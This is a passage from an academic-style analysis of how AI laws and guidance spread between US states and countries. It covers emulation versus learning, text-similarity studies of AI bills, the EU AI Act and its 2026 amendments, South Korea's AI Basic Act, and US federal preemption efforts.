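If researchers can measure how well a rule has worked, they can separate emulation from learning by adding a term to the event history equation:

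ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a(t) + b × (own traits) + c × (share of peers with the rule) + d × (share of peers with the rule × their results)

Results are scored from −1 (clear failure) to +1 (clear success). A state that only emulates has a positive c and a d of zero, while a state that only learns from results has a c of zero and a positive d. The table gives the chance of adoption in a year when 40% of a state's peers have the rule and the first two terms add up to −2.2. The values are invented.

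| Type of state | Peers' results are good | Peers' results are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Emulates (c = 2.5, d = 0) | 23% | 23% |
| Learns (c = 0, d = 2.5) | 23% | 4% |

The two types behave the same way when the rule works well, so researchers can tell them apart only if it has worked poorly for some adopters.

For most AI rules nobody has such a measure, so researchers have to rely on dates, stated reasons and the text of the rules. Dates can rule out learning from results, and they can also point to emulation. A burst of adoptions soon after a respected government acts suggests emulation, because Shipan and Volden's estimates for imitation shrank when they used measures from two years earlier.

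Close copying alone doesn't show whether a state was emulating or learning. In McCann's model, a cautious state that stays near a tested text because small changes could have unpredictable effects has good reason to do so, and is learning. Relying on an expert's endorsement can also resemble learning, since a court may reasonably take the ABA's approval as a sign that a rule is sound. But a court that relied on the ABA's 2012 vote was still emulating, because the ABA had no results from any state when it voted.

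### The ABA as template author

The ABA's text was unusually easy to adopt because every state except California already had a version of the Model Rules, so most courts only had to add a phrase to a comment they already used. Alaska's revised comment, for instance, is identical to the ABA's except that Alaska does not number its comments, according to Open Legal Blog Archive (2018).

The template was harder to use in states whose rules lacked the usual comments. Montana, for example, put the wording in its preamble, and New Jersey declined to adopt it.

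Nearly all of the duty's wording comes from the ABA. In the texts that LexisNexis collected in 2023, 37 of the 40 adopting states used the ABA's words "benefits and risks"; Colorado, Louisiana and Michigan did not. The District of Columbia later chose its own wording, which refers to the standards of competent practitioners. Esquire Solutions called that definition "somewhat circular".

It is harder to say how many states would have adopted some version of the duty without the ABA. Far fewer states have adopted compulsory technology training, which had no ABA template, but training also takes up lawyers' time, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the template. Some courts were also already moving in the same direction, as when Kansas disciplined a lawyer over electronic filing in 2008.

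Even so, the ABA's influence probably explains most of the duty's spread. No scandal or federal order pushed the states to act, and they had no evidence that the comment improved lawyers' conduct. New technology gave every court a reason to consider the subject, but not to amend the same comment in nearly the same words.

The adoption dates do not show whether the states also copied one another. Four states adopted the duty in 2013, a tenth of the 40 that had it by 2021. If the ABA had been the only influence, and a tenth of the remaining adopters had acted each year, about 11 states would have had the duty by the end of 2015, but 21 did. Later courts may have followed earlier ones, or bar committees may have needed two or three years to study the ABA's text.

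### How researchers detect copied text

The simplest way to compare two bills is to count the words they share, ignoring the order. This can show that both concern facial recognition, but not that they contain the same rule. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) instead uses an alignment algorithm that biologists developed to match genetic sequences. The algorithm looks for the pair of passages, one from each text, with the highest score, adding points for matching words and subtracting them for mismatches and gaps.

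Their example comes from two bills on a compact for a balanced budget, one in Alaska and one in North Carolina:

| State | Match | Gap | Match | Mismatch | Match | Mismatch | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | adding | | new | sections | to read: article | 6. | compact for a balanced budget |
| North Carolina | adding | a | new | article | to read: article | 80. | compact for a balanced budget |

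If each matching word earns two points and each mismatch or gap loses one, this stretch scores 17, while the last five words alone score 10. The longer match scores higher, but half of its ten matching words are boilerplate, the procedural language that bills contain whatever their subject. Boilerplate can make unrelated bills look similar, so researchers have to allow for it.

Linder and colleagues applied the method to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Aligning every pair would have taken too much computing power, so they used a search tool to pick the 500 most similar bills for each one. They checked the scores against other evidence. Bills shared more text when their sponsors had similar ideologies and when the National Conference of State Legislatures had listed them as the same policy. States also shared more text when earlier research had linked them by the order in which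 they adopted policies.

They also found that Republican legislators' bills resembled each other across states more than Democrats' bills did. Republicans may share more drafts, or they may agree more closely on what they want.

### Three model bills on AI

A team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University looked for copied text in AI legislation. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions that legislators introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Of these, 240 were in Congress and the rest were in the states and the District of Columbia. The team compared them with three model bills, which are templates that organisations offer to legislators:

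- a bill that the human resources software company Workday reportedly wrote and promoted, which the news site The Record made public in March 2024
- the Online Civil Rights Act, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released in December 2023
- the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, which the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts state laws, finalized in August 2024

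The team split the texts into sentences, dropped those with fewer than ten words and measured how closely the remaining ones matched. The basic formula is:

similarity = 1 − (characters inserted or deleted to turn one text into the other ÷ combined length of both)

The team used a similarity measure that compares the shorter text with the best-fitting part of the longer one. A sentence in a model bill counted as a match if it was at least 80% similar to some part of a legislator's bill. If ten or more sentences matched, the team classed the two bills as highly similar.

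| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where legislators introduced the matching bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), Massachusetts (2), New York (2), Washington (1) |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington (1 each) |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah (1 each) |

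That makes 25 matches, so at most 1.4% of the bills closely resembled any of the three models. One match was the AI Civil Rights Act, a 2024 bill in Congress that the ACLU and the Lawyers' Committee endorsed. It follows the Lawyers' Committee text almost sentence by sentence but leaves out the part on data security.

The 1.4% figure does not measure all copying, because it covers only three templates and omits text that legislators copied from each other or from any other template. The threshold of ten matching sentences also excludes short passages. The ABA's phrase on technology is less than one sentence long, so this method would find no copying among the states that adopted it. Connecticut's SB 2 is a long bill that The Record had identified as similar to the Workday text, but it also fell below the threshold.

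The method can also match texts that differ in substance. If a legislator changes "must notify" to "must not notify" in the sentence "A deployer must notify the consumer before using the tool", the two versions still score above 90%. A high score is therefore a reason to read both bills, but it doesn't establish that they do the same thing.

Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the fall in Workday matches from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. If so, Workday's authorship had become a reason not to copy the template. But the numbers are tiny, and the 2025 figure covers only three and a half months.

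The matches also don't show who copied whom. Three bills from 2023 resemble the Workday text, which became public only in 2024. Workday may have shared it privately with legislators, or its drafters may have borrowed from the bills. The direction of copying is also unclear for the four Lawyers' Committee matches from 2023, because that model came out in December of that year. The team analysed only the latest version of each bill, so legislators could also have added some of the matching text after introducing the bills.

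### Copying within states and between them

Kim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a Georgia Tech dissertation, compared over 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 without limiting the search to particular models. Kim found four patterns:

- legislators reintroduced bills in the same state in later sessions
- they introduced duplicate bills in the same state during a single session
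- bills in different states used similar rhetoric
- bills in different states and different sessions shared a limited amount of text

Much of the repetition was therefore within states. Legislators often refile a bill that failed the year before, which requires no influence from elsewhere. Linder and colleagues left out pairs of bills from the same state, but a study that included them could mistake refiling for diffusion. Kim concludes that similar text often reflects legislative routine and symbolic signalling more than direct diffusion.

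*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper that also covers more than 600 bills from those years, describes copying between states as rare and mostly confined to definitions. Copied definitions can still matter a great deal because they determine which companies and systems a law covers. Two states with the same definition may also have taken it from a third text rather than from each other.

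Kim's work and the ACLU and Brown study both cover bills, most of which never become law. Legislators can introduce a bill to signal interest in a subject, and they may take more care over the text when they expect it to pass. These studies therefore provide little evidence about how often enacted AI laws share their wording.

### State guidance on AI in schools

Copying is easier to see in the advice that state education departments give schools about AI. The advice is not binding, and an agency can usually issue it without a legislative vote. Memon, who helped write Washington state's guidance, Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington examined 1,539 pages of guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (November 2026). They traced the sources that the documents cited and compared their wording.

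The 36 documents cite 328 different sources, but two-thirds of these appear in only one document. The most common is a federal student privacy law, which 29 documents cite. TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that publishes model guidance, appears in 28, as does the US Department of Education. Code.org, a nonprofit that helped launch TeachAI, appears in 16.

Citations between the education departments are much less common. Memon and colleagues found 61 of the 1,260 possible links from one of the 36 jurisdictions to another. In 53 cases, the document only listed or referred to the other state's work. In the other eight, it explicitly adopted something from the other state, as Wisconsin did with material "borrowed from" Washington. Fifteen jurisdictions cited no other state.

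Oregon, North Carolina and Washington were among the most cited, and all three had published by January 2024. Early publishers have had more time to be cited, but only four states cite California, which published in September 2023, a month after Oregon.

Some departments copied their text directly from TeachAI. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Citation counts alone would not show how much the departments took, so the researchers also searched for shared wording and found 6,239 overlapping ten-word phrases across the documents.

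On average, two states shared about 13% of the sources that either cited, and pairs in the same region did not share detectably more than other pairs. The topics the documents covered were also almost unrelated to a state's politics, school spending or population. The one exception was that states with more Native American students were more likely to discuss tribal communities.

Memon and colleagues suggest that education departments rely on outside experts because they lack time, money or technical knowledge. They did not test this directly, but it fits the heavy use of a ready-made template. They also interpret citations between states as evidence that states learn from one another. This is true in the everyday sense of "learn", but a citation does not show that a department had evidence of how another state's advice worked in classrooms. Borrowing advice without such evidence is emulation.

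As with the lawyers' duty, a national organisation supplied text that many states could use. But TeachAI had less influence over the final wording than the ABA did. Most departments that cited TeachAI did not reproduce its template, whereas most courts that adopted the duty used the ABA's phrase verbatim.

### When similar problems produce similar text

Two governments can produce similar rules without copying if they face the same problem and have few ways to describe it. For example, almost any public AI register, in which a government lists the AI systems it uses, needs the name of each system and of the organisation responsible for it.

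Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared which of 23 types of information each register requested. For each pair of registers, they calculated:

similarity = types of information that both request ÷ types that at least one requests

If two registers each request eight types of information and share only the four basics that any register would need, their similarity is still 4 ÷ 12, or 33%.

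Across 120 pairs of real registers, the average similarity was 53%. The two most similar pairs were Chile and Colombia, at 85%, and Mexico and a European collection covering many countries, at 83%. The first pair might reflect borrowing between nearby countries, but proximity would not explain the second.

Das and Guha also tested whether registers that began around the same time were more alike, as they might be if governments were following a current model. Pairs that began within two years of each other averaged 54.0%, compared with 50.4% for the rest. If timing made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. Das and Guha conclude that similarity alone cannot establish borrowing. The test does not rule out borrowing either, because a government could have copied a much older register.

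The objection is strongest against studies that compare topics or types of information. It is weaker against long runs of identical words, because drafters can phrase the same requirement in many ways, so the long run of words that New York's and South Carolina's competence comments share is good evidence of a connection. Copied mistakes, like those in the fair trade laws, are even better evidence, since no shared problem would lead two legislatures to make the same misprint.

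Even unmistakable copying does not show why a jurisdiction copied. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois share wording, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as an apparently "intentionally coordinated set". Coordinating states may share a text so that companies face the same requirements in each state, rather than because any of them defers to the text's author.

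## Competition between jurisdictions, within and across national borders

A government that copies a neighbour's AI law to spare companies a second set of requirements is already considering where those companies do business. The mechanism is competition if this consideration decides whether the government adopts, softens or refuses a rule.

Competition between jurisdictions can weaken or strengthen rules. Governments may weaken their rules to attract or keep companies, which critics call a race to the bottom. But companies may find it cheapest to follow one large market's strict rule everywhere, which makes it easier for other governments to adopt the same rule.

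### When rules weaken and when they spread

Two similar hypothetical states could each adopt an AI rule worth a total of $3 million a year to its own residents. If only one state has the rule, business worth m million dollars a year moves from that state to the other. The table shows one state's gain, in millions of dollars, compared with neither state having the rule.

| This state's choice | Other state has the rule | Other state does not |
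|---|---|---|
| Have the rule | 3 | 3 − m |
| Go without it | m | 0 |

If m is 5, a state does better without the rule, whether the other state has it (5 against 3) or not (0 against −2). Both states therefore go without it and gain nothing, although each would have gained 3 if both had adopted it. If m is 1, a state does better with the rule in either case, so both keep it. Rules weaken when the business at stake is worth more to a state than the rule is.

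How much business moves depends on what companies find profitable. Suppose a company sells an AI product in a strict market and a lax one. It earns $60 million in the lax market. Building a version that complies with the strict rule costs $20 million, and selling that version in the lax market reduces earnings there by $5 million because customers like it less. The last three columns show the company's profit in millions of dollars. The figures are invented.

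| Strict market earns | Cost of maintaining two versions | Sell the compliant version everywhere | Sell two versions | Leave the strict market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | **135** | 125 | 60 |
| 100 | 2 | 135 | **138** | 60 |
| 15 | 15 | 50 | 40 | **60** |

When the strict market is large and a second version of the product is expensive to make, companies follow the strict rule in both markets, so it reaches customers in the lax market without a new law there. If a second version is cheap, the rule affects only the strict market. If the strict market is small, companies leave it, which gives its government a reason to soften the rule.

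Many AI laws apply wherever a company has users, so a company would have to leave the market to escape them, not just move its office. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, can require a foreign company with no office there to appoint a local representative. According to the US Commerce Department's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, this requirement can apply to companies with at least a million daily users in Korea or with revenue above certain thresholds. A threat to relocate should be more effective against rules that apply to activity in a particular place, such as limits on building data centres.

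### Separating competition from learning

Boehmke and Witmer (2004), in *Disentangling Diffusion*, found a way to distinguish competition from learning by looking at what states did after they first adopted a policy. They studied casino-style gambling on Native American land. To open a casino there, a Native nation must first reach an agreement, called a compact, with the state. A state can sign more than one compact, so the number of compacts shows how far it has expanded the policy.

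A state deciding whether to allow these casinos at all can learn from its neighbours' experience. Once it has casinos, it needs that evidence less. Competition continues after the first compact, because each new casino across the border can draw away customers, jobs and tax revenue. Boehmke and Witmer therefore expected learning to affect only the first adoption and competition to affect both adoption and expansion. They used a model that predicts how many compacts a state signs each year, whereas ordinary event history analysis stops at the first compact. The results matched both expectations.

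The method still depends on an assumption about when learning stops. A state with one casino might watch a neighbour with ten to see whether more casinos bring more crime, and this learning would look like competition in the data. The number of compacts also depends on how many Native nations want casinos.

An amendment is the closest counterpart in AI law to an extra compact. If a jurisdiction keeps adjusting its law when its rivals adjust theirs, competition becomes a more likely explanation. But a government may also amend a law because of problems at home, so the test works only where researchers can tell the two motives apart.

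### Why lawyers had little to compete over

Competition between states could hardly have affected the duty of technology competence. Lawyers need a licence for each state where they practise, and clients with a case in Ohio need someone who can appear in Ohio's courts. Few lawyers would seek admission in another state to avoid a phrase that carries no penalty of its own. In the first table's terms, m was close to zero. Even New Jersey's bar association, which opposed the wording because of its vagueness and the risk of discipline, did not object that lawyers would lose business to other states.

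AI developers are more mobile. They sell much the same model everywhere and choose where to spend billions of dollars on data centres and offices. Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, vary more in how mobile they are. A hospital can't easily leave a state, but an online lender can stop lending there.

Companies have warned that they or their staff might leave. SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, was stricter than the later SB 53. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The timing suggests that the warning may have influenced him, but his main objection in his veto message was that the bill selected models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

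Virginia provides clearer evidence of motive. In March 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill on high-risk AI, saying it would harm job creation and business investment. His reason fits the definition of competition, but a governor who disliked regulation on principle might have given the same one. His statement also does not show that any company had threatened to leave or promised to invest.

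Solid evidence that such a threat or promise changed the text of an AI bill is hard to find. Much of the bargaining would happen in private, and a company has reason to threaten to leave even if it doesn't intend to. The best evidence would be successive drafts showing that legislators removed a provision after a company made its investment conditional on that change.

Bill counts are weak evidence against a general race to the bottom. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, counted AI bills from the 2023 and 2024 sessions in 43 states. California, New York and Massachusetts had some of the higher counts, while North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho had one bill each. If fear of losing AI companies discouraged legislators from acting, California should have introduced unusually few bills, because it has the most to lose. But introducing a bill takes little effort,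 and California's legislature has the staff and time to introduce more bills on most subjects.

Governments can also compete for investment without changing their AI bills. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the legislator in charge of Brazil's AI bill in the lower house, asked for priority for a separate bill encouraging investment in data centres and ruled out adding the incentives to the AI bill (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). Comparing only drafts of the AI bill would miss this kind of competition.

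### The California and Brussels effects

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how competition between jurisdictions can make rules stricter, which he named the California effect. California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States, and carmakers had to meet them to sell in its very large market. The effect occurs only if a rich jurisdiction with a large market prefers strict rules and outside companies want access to that market. Companies that have already paid to comply may then support the same rule elsewhere, since it removes the advantage of rivals that have not.

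Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, applied a similar idea to the European Union in 2012 and called it the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Bradford's conditions to AI. They argued that companies are more likely to follow EU rules outside the EU when:

- the EU market is large and multinational companies serve much of it
- EU rules are stricter than other jurisdictions' rules in at least some respects
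- EU regulators have the expertise to write workable rules and enforce them
- demand for the product does not fall much when compliance raises its price or limits its functions
- making a separate version for other markets is expensive

Maintaining separate versions of a product for different jurisdictions costs much more under some AI rules than others. A company can show a Korean-language notice only to Korean users at little cost. But if complying means changing how it trains a model, the company may need two models and two teams to maintain them. Separate versions are even less practical under some frontier rules, because once a company publishes its safety practices for California, people in Texas can read them too.

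Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies voluntarily follow a rule outside the jurisdiction that made it, from a de jure effect, in which other jurisdictions copy the rule into law. Either can happen without the other. A company might label AI images worldwide because of one jurisdiction's rule, though no other legislature has passed one. A legislature can also copy a labelling rule that companies elsewhere have ignored.

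They describe four channels through which a foreign government might come to copy EU law:

| Channel | How it works | Closest diffusion mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | A government expects the EU's rule to be good and to suit its own goals | Learning or emulation |
| Multilateral | The EU promotes its approach in international negotiations and institutions | None fits well |
| Voluntary compliance | Companies already follow the EU rule, so adopting it adds little burden | Competition |
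| Conditionality | The EU offers incentives, for instance through trade rules | Coercion, if the pressure is strong |

In the multilateral channel, governments agree on a joint standard, a mechanism that Blatter and colleagues thought was missing from the usual list.

Voluntary compliance could also make copying less likely. If every major company already labels its images, a legislature may see no need to require labels. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people trust the companies to keep labeling without a law.

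### Predictions for the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU published the final law in July 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and imposes detailed duties on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. It requires disclosure for some lower-risk systems and adds no rules for most others. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

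Siegmann and Anderljung published their predictions in August 2022, when the Act was still a proposal. They expected parts of the Act, but not all of it, to spread both through voluntary compliance and through other jurisdictions copying them into law.

They thought voluntary compliance was most likely for high-risk products sold internationally, such as medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal technology and some biometric systems. Requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity seemed especially likely to spread this way. They expected less effect on credit scoring and many government systems, because those markets are more regional. They cited an estimate that high-risk systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market, so most products would have been unaffected even if the rules for high-risk systems had spread fully.

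They expected countries that traded heavily with the EU to copy its laws the most. They considered China more likely than the United States to copy parts of the Act, because China had borrowed from EU law before. They also expected the EU to have more influence than Washington or Beijing, partly because the United States seemed unlikely to adopt stricter rules.

The main prediction about companies was still untested in December 2026 because the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect. Companies may prepare early, but this is weak evidence about whether they will sell the same version everywhere once they have to comply.

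General-purpose models offer an earlier test of the EU's influence, but a California law has made the results harder to interpret. Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU regulation might have a worldwide effect on these models too, although the 2021 proposal had no specific rules for them. The final Act does, and those rules have applied since August 2025. California has required frontier developers to publish safety practices since January 2026, so a company that publishes one set of practices for the world could be responding to either law.

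### The EU's delays and amendments

The EU changed the Act before its high-risk rules took effect. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dates from July 8, 2026. The EU published it on July 24, and it came into force three days later (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) followed its progress). The main changes were:

| Subject | Before | After |
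|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring software | Rules apply from August 2026 | Rules apply from December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Rules apply from August 2027 | Rules apply from August 2028 |
| Staff's knowledge of AI | Organisations must ensure it is sufficient | Organisations must take measures to support its development |
| AI that makes realistic intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |

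*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, says that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. That claim is hard to reconcile with the change to the duty on staff's knowledge, because that duty had applied since February 2025. The new wording is closer to the lawyers' duty of technology competence, which also calls for effort without setting a level of skill.

The official explanation for the delays, given in the amending law, is that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance, so the burden was heavier than expected. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only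 in October 2026.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, points out that politicians also described the amendments to the EU AI Act as a way to protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and argues that the amendments mostly bought time, leaving the burden on high-risk systems largely in place. The policy scholar Philip Haynes, in ALFIE's commentary *EU AI Act implementation*, likewise connects the amendments to a debate about balancing innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

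The missed deadlines could justify a delay even if the EU had no foreign rivals. They do not explain the softer duty on staff's knowledge, for which the amending law's stated reason is the burden on companies, particularly small ones. A simple race to the bottom would only loosen rules, yet the amendments also added a ban. Competition was therefore probably only one influence on them. A better test will come in 2027, because if the EU postpones the high-risk rules again after the standards are ready, missing standards could no longer plausibly explain the delay.

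The delays also weaken one condition for a Brussels effect, the regulatory capacity that Siegmann and Anderljung expected to help the EU's rules spread. When an authority needs more than three years to produce its first technical standard, companies have less to follow in the meantime and other governments have less to copy.

### Which foreign laws reuse EU concepts

South Korea, Japan and Vietnam passed AI laws after the EU did, and Brazil's Congress has been considering one. The table compares them with the EU Act.

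| Country | Progress | EU concepts in the text | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed December 2024; in force January 2026 | Risk classes, human oversight, record-keeping, transparency | No list of banned AI practices; much lower fines |
| Japan | Passed May 2025 | Very few | No risk classes and no fines; promotes AI research and use |
| Vietnam | Passed December 2025; in force March 2026 | Risk classes, with more duties for high-risk systems | Three risk levels; much of the law promotes domestic industry |
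| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024; lower house delayed its vote in 2026 | Banned uses and a high-risk class | Includes payments for copyrighted work used in AI |

The EU's influence is best documented in South Korea's AI law. Andrews reported in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map* that the law shows this influence in how it classifies risk and treats oversight, records and transparency. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes the law as part of an international turn towards risk-based regulation, following the EU's Act and Colorado's, though Colorado later retreated. Korea's legislature voted before any part of the EU Act applied, so it could not have learned from the Act's effects. If it copied the EU's categories, it did so because of the EU's reputation or reasoning, or the advantages of compatible rules.

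The Korean act is nevertheless much lighter. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, compared with at least €35 million under the EU Act (Lee 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). Impact assessments are voluntary, though government agencies are supposed to favour products that have had one (Tanium, *What you need to know about South Korea's new AI law*). The two acts also treat sexual deepfakes differently. The Basic Act only requires labels on such images, but a separate Korean law makes it a crime to create them with intent to distribute them. Comparing only the AI acts would therefore exaggerate the gap between Korea and the EU on this point.

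Korea's rules for the most powerful systems use a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as the US state laws, while the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Matching a round number is weak evidence of copying, but it suggests that Korea did not simply import the EU's package. It also complicates the prediction that Washington would have less influence than Brussels, though that prediction concerned the spread of stricter rules, and the American threshold is less strict because it is ten times higher and so covers fewer models.

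Brazil's bill resembles the EU Act more closely, but it has moved slowly. In June 2026 the president of the lower house postponed the vote to seek agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a further delay until after the elections. At a Senate debate in August, experts and government representatives were still discussing how to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026). The EU's categories give Brazil a starting point, but they do not resolve domestic disputes like this one.

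The political scientist Kurt Weyland's distinction between principles and models, described in Gilardi's survey, helps explain the pattern. A principle gives a general direction, while a model prescribes one specific way to organise a policy. Models tend to spread with few changes, and principles with many. So far the EU has exported the principle that duties should increase with risk more successfully than its detailed model for applying it. The ABA's wording on technology competence was a much smaller model, and most states copied it verbatim.

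The prediction that other governments would copy EU law was therefore partly right. Several adopted ideas inspired by the EU, but trade with the EU doesn't reliably predict which governments did. South Korea, Japan and Vietnam all have trade agreements with the EU, yet Japan took very little from the EU's AI Act. Risk-based regulation has also long been used in fields such as medicine and product safety, so a country that sorts AI into risk classes may not have taken the idea from the EU.

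### South Korea's grace period

South Korea also provides the clearest sign that hesitation in one jurisdiction can spread to another. Companies had asked for more time, and one legislator had proposed a delay until 2029. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% said they were not ready to comply. The government kept the January 2026 start date but deferred fines for at least a year. Lee reports that it deferred them partly because even the EU, with a longer timetable, had run into delays.

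The government announced the length of the grace period on November 12, 2025, a week before the European Commission proposed its own postponement. So the government must have been reacting to earlier problems in Europe, such as the missed standards deadlines.

This could be learning, because the EU's difficulties were evidence that such a law takes a long time to implement. It could also be competition, if Korean officials worried about burdening their companies while European rivals waited. The government's other choices suggest economic aims mattered. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes official documents that sought an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government added "Strategy" to the name of the National AI Committee, which supervises the law, and interprets this as a shift from oversight to growth. But the government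 can still investigate and impose fines during the grace period in exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life.

In November 2026 that committee decided that the government should normally amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new AI laws (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Defence and security, which the Basic Act does not cover, are to get separate legislation. If other countries take the same approach, AI rules could spread through amendments to privacy, consumer and election laws, and a count of new AI acts would miss them.

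## Federal pressure and preemption

American states that look to one another when making laws also have to consider the federal government, which can override state laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law displaces any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can bar states entirely from regulating some subjects. The federal government can also sue a state, attach conditions to its funding, or threaten any of these steps.

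### How pressure from above changes a state's decision

In 1984 Congress told states to set the drinking age at 21 or lose part of their highway money, and by 1988 every state had complied. The states were responding more to Congress than to each other, although their adoptions would look like rapid diffusion on a chart. Most federal pressure on AI rules instead discourages adoption.

A simple formula shows how such pressure works:

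value of adopting = q × B − C − r × F

B is the rule's benefit to the state if it survives, q is the chance that it survives, and C is the cost of passing and defending it. F is the federal money at stake, and r is the chance that the state loses it. As an invented example, suppose C is $3 million, F is $4 million, and a threat lowers q from 1 to 0.6 and raises r from 0 to 0.25.

| Benefit if the rule survives | Value without a threat | Value with a threat |
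|---|---|---|
| $10 million | +$7 million | +$2 million |
| $5 million | +$2 million | −$1 million |

Federal threats stop only the states with less to gain from passing a law, so a few laws passed in defiance of Washington don't prove that the threats had no effect.

The threat of federal preemption can also lead states to legislate sooner. If legislators expect Congress to spare laws already in force, they have a reason to act first, as North Carolina's local governments did with smoking rules. They may also act sooner if they expect Congress to borrow from existing state laws when it drafts its own.

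### From the moratorium to the executive order

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, recounts in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). The White House then pushed for a pause on state AI laws in the annual defence bill (Roll Call, *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws*, 2025), but that also failed. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had supported the idea but conceded on December 2 that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

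President Trump signed an executive order nine days later. A president cannot repeal a state's law by order, so the text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mostly consists of instructions to federal officials:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state AI laws and deny the states concerned some of the remaining money from a $42.5 billion rural broadband programme.
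- All departments were to consider making other grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or on its agreeing not to enforce them while it has the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful output.

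The broadband funding condition has a weaker legal basis than the drinking-age condition. Congress itself attached the drinking-age condition to highway money, whereas the executive branch is adding the broadband condition to money that Congress had already provided. Trump's order allows for this problem by applying the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

The agencies have also been slow. The FTC's statement was due by March 11, 2026, but the commission did not vote to seek comment on a draft until July 1. The draft argued that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Regardless of the FTC's wider powers, a policy statement only describes how an agency interprets the law, and courts can disagree. No court had ruled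 on the FTC's theory by November 29, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the year's federal actions.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that Trump had called for in the order. It used the framework to ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase from the order. Trump had also told officials not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure or the state's own use of AI.

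### The bills in Congress

The proposals that followed in Congress differ widely in what they would leave to the states.

| Proposal in 2026 | State rules it would displace | State rules it would spare |
|---|---|---|
| House discussion draft, June | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Laws on using or deploying AI |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports | Generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and rules on the state's own purchases and use |
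| Senate negotiations, September | State AI laws, to an unpublished extent | Not published |
| Revised plan for the FRONTIER Act, November | Laws weaker than the federal one | Laws more protective than the federal one |

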